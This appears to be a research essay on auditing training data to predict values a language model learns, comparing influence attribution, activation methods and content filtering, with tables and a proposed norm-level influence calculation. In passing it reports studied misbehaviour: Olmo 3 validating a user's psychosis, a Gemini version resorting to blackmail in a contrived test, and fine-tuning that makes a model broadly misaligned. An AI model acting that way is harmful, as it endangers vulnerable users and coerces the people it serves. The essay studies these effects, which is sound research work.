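The figure of 0.741 is less impressive than it looks, because many of the 265 values move together. In the original test, the sample replies that most strongly favour certain values are largely refusals. A reply can show respect for "intellectual property rights", for example, by declining to help copy something. A model that refuses less will therefore appear to lose many values at once. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the change during preference training to fewer refusals, and think their method probably detected this simpler shift.

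A correlation of 0.741 across 265 values would have a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.79 if the values were independent. But if they all changed with refusal, a method could get a high correlation by predicting only whether refusals would go up or down, and a random guess would be right half the time. The evidence from one training run would then be closer to one correct guess than to 265.

The researchers built a second test from prompts and sample replies designed to avoid refusals. Changes in values still correlated with the original refusal measure, though less strongly, so a broader safety trait probably connects the two. On some models, the predictions were better than refusal alone could explain. Similarly, in an audit of norms, views on wives' obedience, divorce and married women's work may all reflect a general traditionalism, so 30 questions about marriage may amount to far fewer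 than 30 independent tests.

Other experiments show that the effect of the data depends on the model trained on it. In one preference dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so comparing the two predicted that training would make the model safer. Training made it less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. Comparing the two answers in each pair would have helped explain the occupation results in OLMo, but it is not always enough, so the auditor also needs the model's own answer.

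Another experiment swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs. The swapped version pushed the model towards safety more strongly than the original pushed it away, although both contained the same text.

### How far the result applies to pretraining

The study concerns post-training data, and its methods can't forecast the result of pretraining from scratch. The methods that use activations or gradients need a model that already represents the values, and a new model's weights are random. The comparison with the model's own reply needs a model that can write one. An auditor could apply the methods to a copy saved during pretraining, since persona vectors worked very early in Olmo 3's run, but no one seems to have tested whether the forecasts would be accurate.

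The finding that values can be spread thinly through a dataset probably does carry over. Calculating the predictions from 1% of the examples gave similar results to using all of them. That is encouraging for audits, which rely on samples, but it makes searching for a few responsible documents less promising.

Pretraining also changes the effect of later training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models, which score replies during post-training. The models' values differed depending on the base model they started from, and this influence persisted across different sources and amounts of preference data. Forecasts based on post-training data alone therefore leave out part of the cause. *Value Drifts* (2025), another study of how values change in post-training, explicitly excludes pretraining.

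### Why the top document doesn't explain the behaviour

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also argues that attribution, as people usually practise it, answers the wrong question. After preference training, Olmo 3 had learned to validate a user's psychosis. An attribution method scored every preference pair for its influence on this behaviour. The top pair favoured complying over refusing, while the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusing. The ranking doesn't show why the model learned from one and not the other. The test prompt may have resembled the top pair more closely, or the model may have learned a general habit of going along with users.

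Attribution ranks training documents by their influence on a behaviour, so it always returns a top document, even for behaviour that most of the data opposes. If a model defends wifely obedience, the top document might be a sermon. A search for text supporting obedience might return the same sermon for a model that rejects obedience. Finding the sermon therefore doesn't explain why a model defends obedience when its data also contains feminist columns. The researchers conclude that predicting what a whole dataset will teach is a better test of understanding.

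Defenders of attribution can reply that corpus counts don't show causes either. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analysed changes in Olmo's weights to find behaviours the model had acquired in fine-tuning. Political content made up 1.74% to 3.74% of the fine-tuning data but matched none of the detected changes. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only 0.10% to 0.13% and matched three. The Midjourney percentages are based on only a handful of examples, and the method may have missed some political effects, but frequency was a poor guide to which changes it detected.

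Sindlinger and colleagues cite similar evidence from pretraining that models tend to learn which words occur together without learning the fact that connects them, and that they can also recall facts whose parts never appeared together in the matched text. They also describe a study of 15 grammatical patterns by Dai and colleagues (2026), in which removing the most influential sentences that the researchers' filters had *not* matched lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did. Attribution had found useful text that a search for the pattern missed, and an auditor of presupposed norms would want it to do the same.

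I think both objections succeed.

But the argument about top documents applies only to rankings. The full set of scores could show how much the opposing text offset the supporting text's influence. Either way, confirming a cause requires retraining.

### Choosing what to remove

Audits and attribution compete most directly as ways to choose which data to remove. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tested their methods on a case where they already knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

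| How the researchers chose examples | Share of harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in the model's activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier of the model's activity) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

Having a language model read the examples, the method closest to an audit, worked best. The influence function did little better than random removal, even though it caught slightly more harmful examples than the activity method.

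As described earlier, the methods mostly failed on the habits that Olmo picks up from ordinary example dialogues, with refusals the main exception. Removing bold markers from all the training examples didn't make the model use bold less often. A copy trained only on coding problems still gave left-leaning answers and presented both sides of an argument. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant character that almost any dialogue can bring out. They used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, on about 25,000 examples, so a full run might give different results.

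Text can also transmit a trait that no reader would notice in it. According to *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a version of Gemini confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test largely because of the model that had written its training examples. Filtering those examples for blackmail could easily miss the cause.

Filtering by content works better for removing knowledge of a recognisable subject. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, filtering pretraining text lowered scores on a test of hazardous biology with little effect on unrelated knowledge, although one of the filters removed about 10% of the data. Filtering might also work for a norm that is stated in distinctive wording. The Olmo habits are probably the better guide for a norm that ordinary writing assumes without stating.

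An auditor should start with a classifier that reads the text, add a probe if the weights are available, and always include a random-removal control. Retraining accounted for most of Rosser and Lee's costs, so a cheaper scoring method saves relatively little.

### Adding up influence by kind of text

Audits and attribution can also work together. The study of social reasoning in Olmo 3 by Matlin and colleagues does this by sorting documents into kinds, as an audit would. For a benchmark b and a kind of text k,

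influence(b, k) = average of s(j, q) over documents j of kind k and questions q in b

where s(j, q) is the influence of a document on a question. Automatic classifiers assigned each document a topic and a format, such as "Literature" and "Q&A Forum". The team sampled up to 10,000 documents for each of the 576 combinations, or 5.68 million in all. The whole project took about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, which would keep eight of them busy for more than six months.

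*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, with tests of scientific reasoning, scientific knowledge and social-science knowledge. SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the 576 kinds of text correlated with those of the other tests at only 0.06 to 0.22, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. According to Ai2, social reasoning drew unusually heavily on narrative and interpersonal writing, while the other tests drew more on technical documentation and science writing.

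The most influential kind of document for SocialIQA was an odd combination, literature in the format of customer support. Its influence score was 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA, but below average for the other three tests. These documents average 245 words and often use "I" and "you". An auditor should read some of them before interpreting the label, because the classifiers may have grouped pages that have little to do with either literature or customer support.

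According to HCAI-Lab, the team checked the scores by making the model unlearn the 200 most influential documents in each topic and comparing the loss of accuracy with that from unlearning 1,000 random documents on the same topic. For SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents typically lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. The difference was 0.2 points for each of the two knowledge tests and −0.3 points for scientific reasoning. This supports the ranking of documents *within* a topic for SocialIQA. It doesn't test whether literature matters more than, say, software, because both sets of documents in each comparison came from the same topic.

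A rare kind of text can have a high average influence and still contribute little to the model, and kinds vary widely in size. The largest in Dolma 3 is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. To estimate a kind's total contribution, an auditor would multiply its average influence by the number of times such documents appeared in training.

### A proposal for norms

The same calculation could use labels for norms instead of topics and formats, though no one appears to have tried this. An audit would label passages about marriage by how they present the norm that wives should obey their husbands. Attribution would then score each passage by its influence on "A wife should obey her husband" minus its influence on "A husband should obey his wife". The numbers below are invented, and the units of influence are arbitrary.

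| Label | Passages seen in training | Average influence | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the norm | 25,000 | 4.0 | 100,000 |
| Opposes it | 40,000 | −1.5 | −60,000 |
| Reports that others held it | 60,000 | 0.2 | 12,000 |
| Presupposes it | 2,000,000 | 0.03 | 60,000 |

An audit of the passages that take a side would give a stance score of −0.23, suggesting that the corpus leans against obedience. A list of the most influential passages would probably consist of sermons. The totals are more informative than either, and would begin to explain why the opposing passages did not outweigh the others. They suggest that opposing passages are more common than asserting ones, but that each has less than half as much influence, and that millions of passages that merely presuppose the norm cancel out their effect.

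The row for presupposed norms would be the hardest to measure. If the influence of single passages has a standard deviation of 5, the average over a sample of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.05. Over two million passages, that gives an error of 100,000, which is larger than the total. A sample of 250,000 would reduce the error to 20,000. For asserted norms, a sample of 10,000 would be more than enough, since the error in the total would be only 1,250.

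Labelling errors would make the categories look more alike. If 40% of the passages labelled as asserting the norm only reported it, their average influence would appear to be 2.48 instead of 4. The auditor should also compare the passages under each label with neutral passages about marriage from the same sources.

The sum of individual influence scores can be far from the actual effect of removing a whole group, so an auditor would use the totals mainly to decide which labels to test. Fine-tuning results from Kowal and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. They grouped examples by the concepts they contained, removed the most influential groups and retrained. This reduced the "evil" trait more when they selected the groups with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. For norms, the auditor would write down the expected effect of removing each label, then retrain small models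 without it. The combined method would be worth the extra work only if it predicted those effects better than the passage counts alone.
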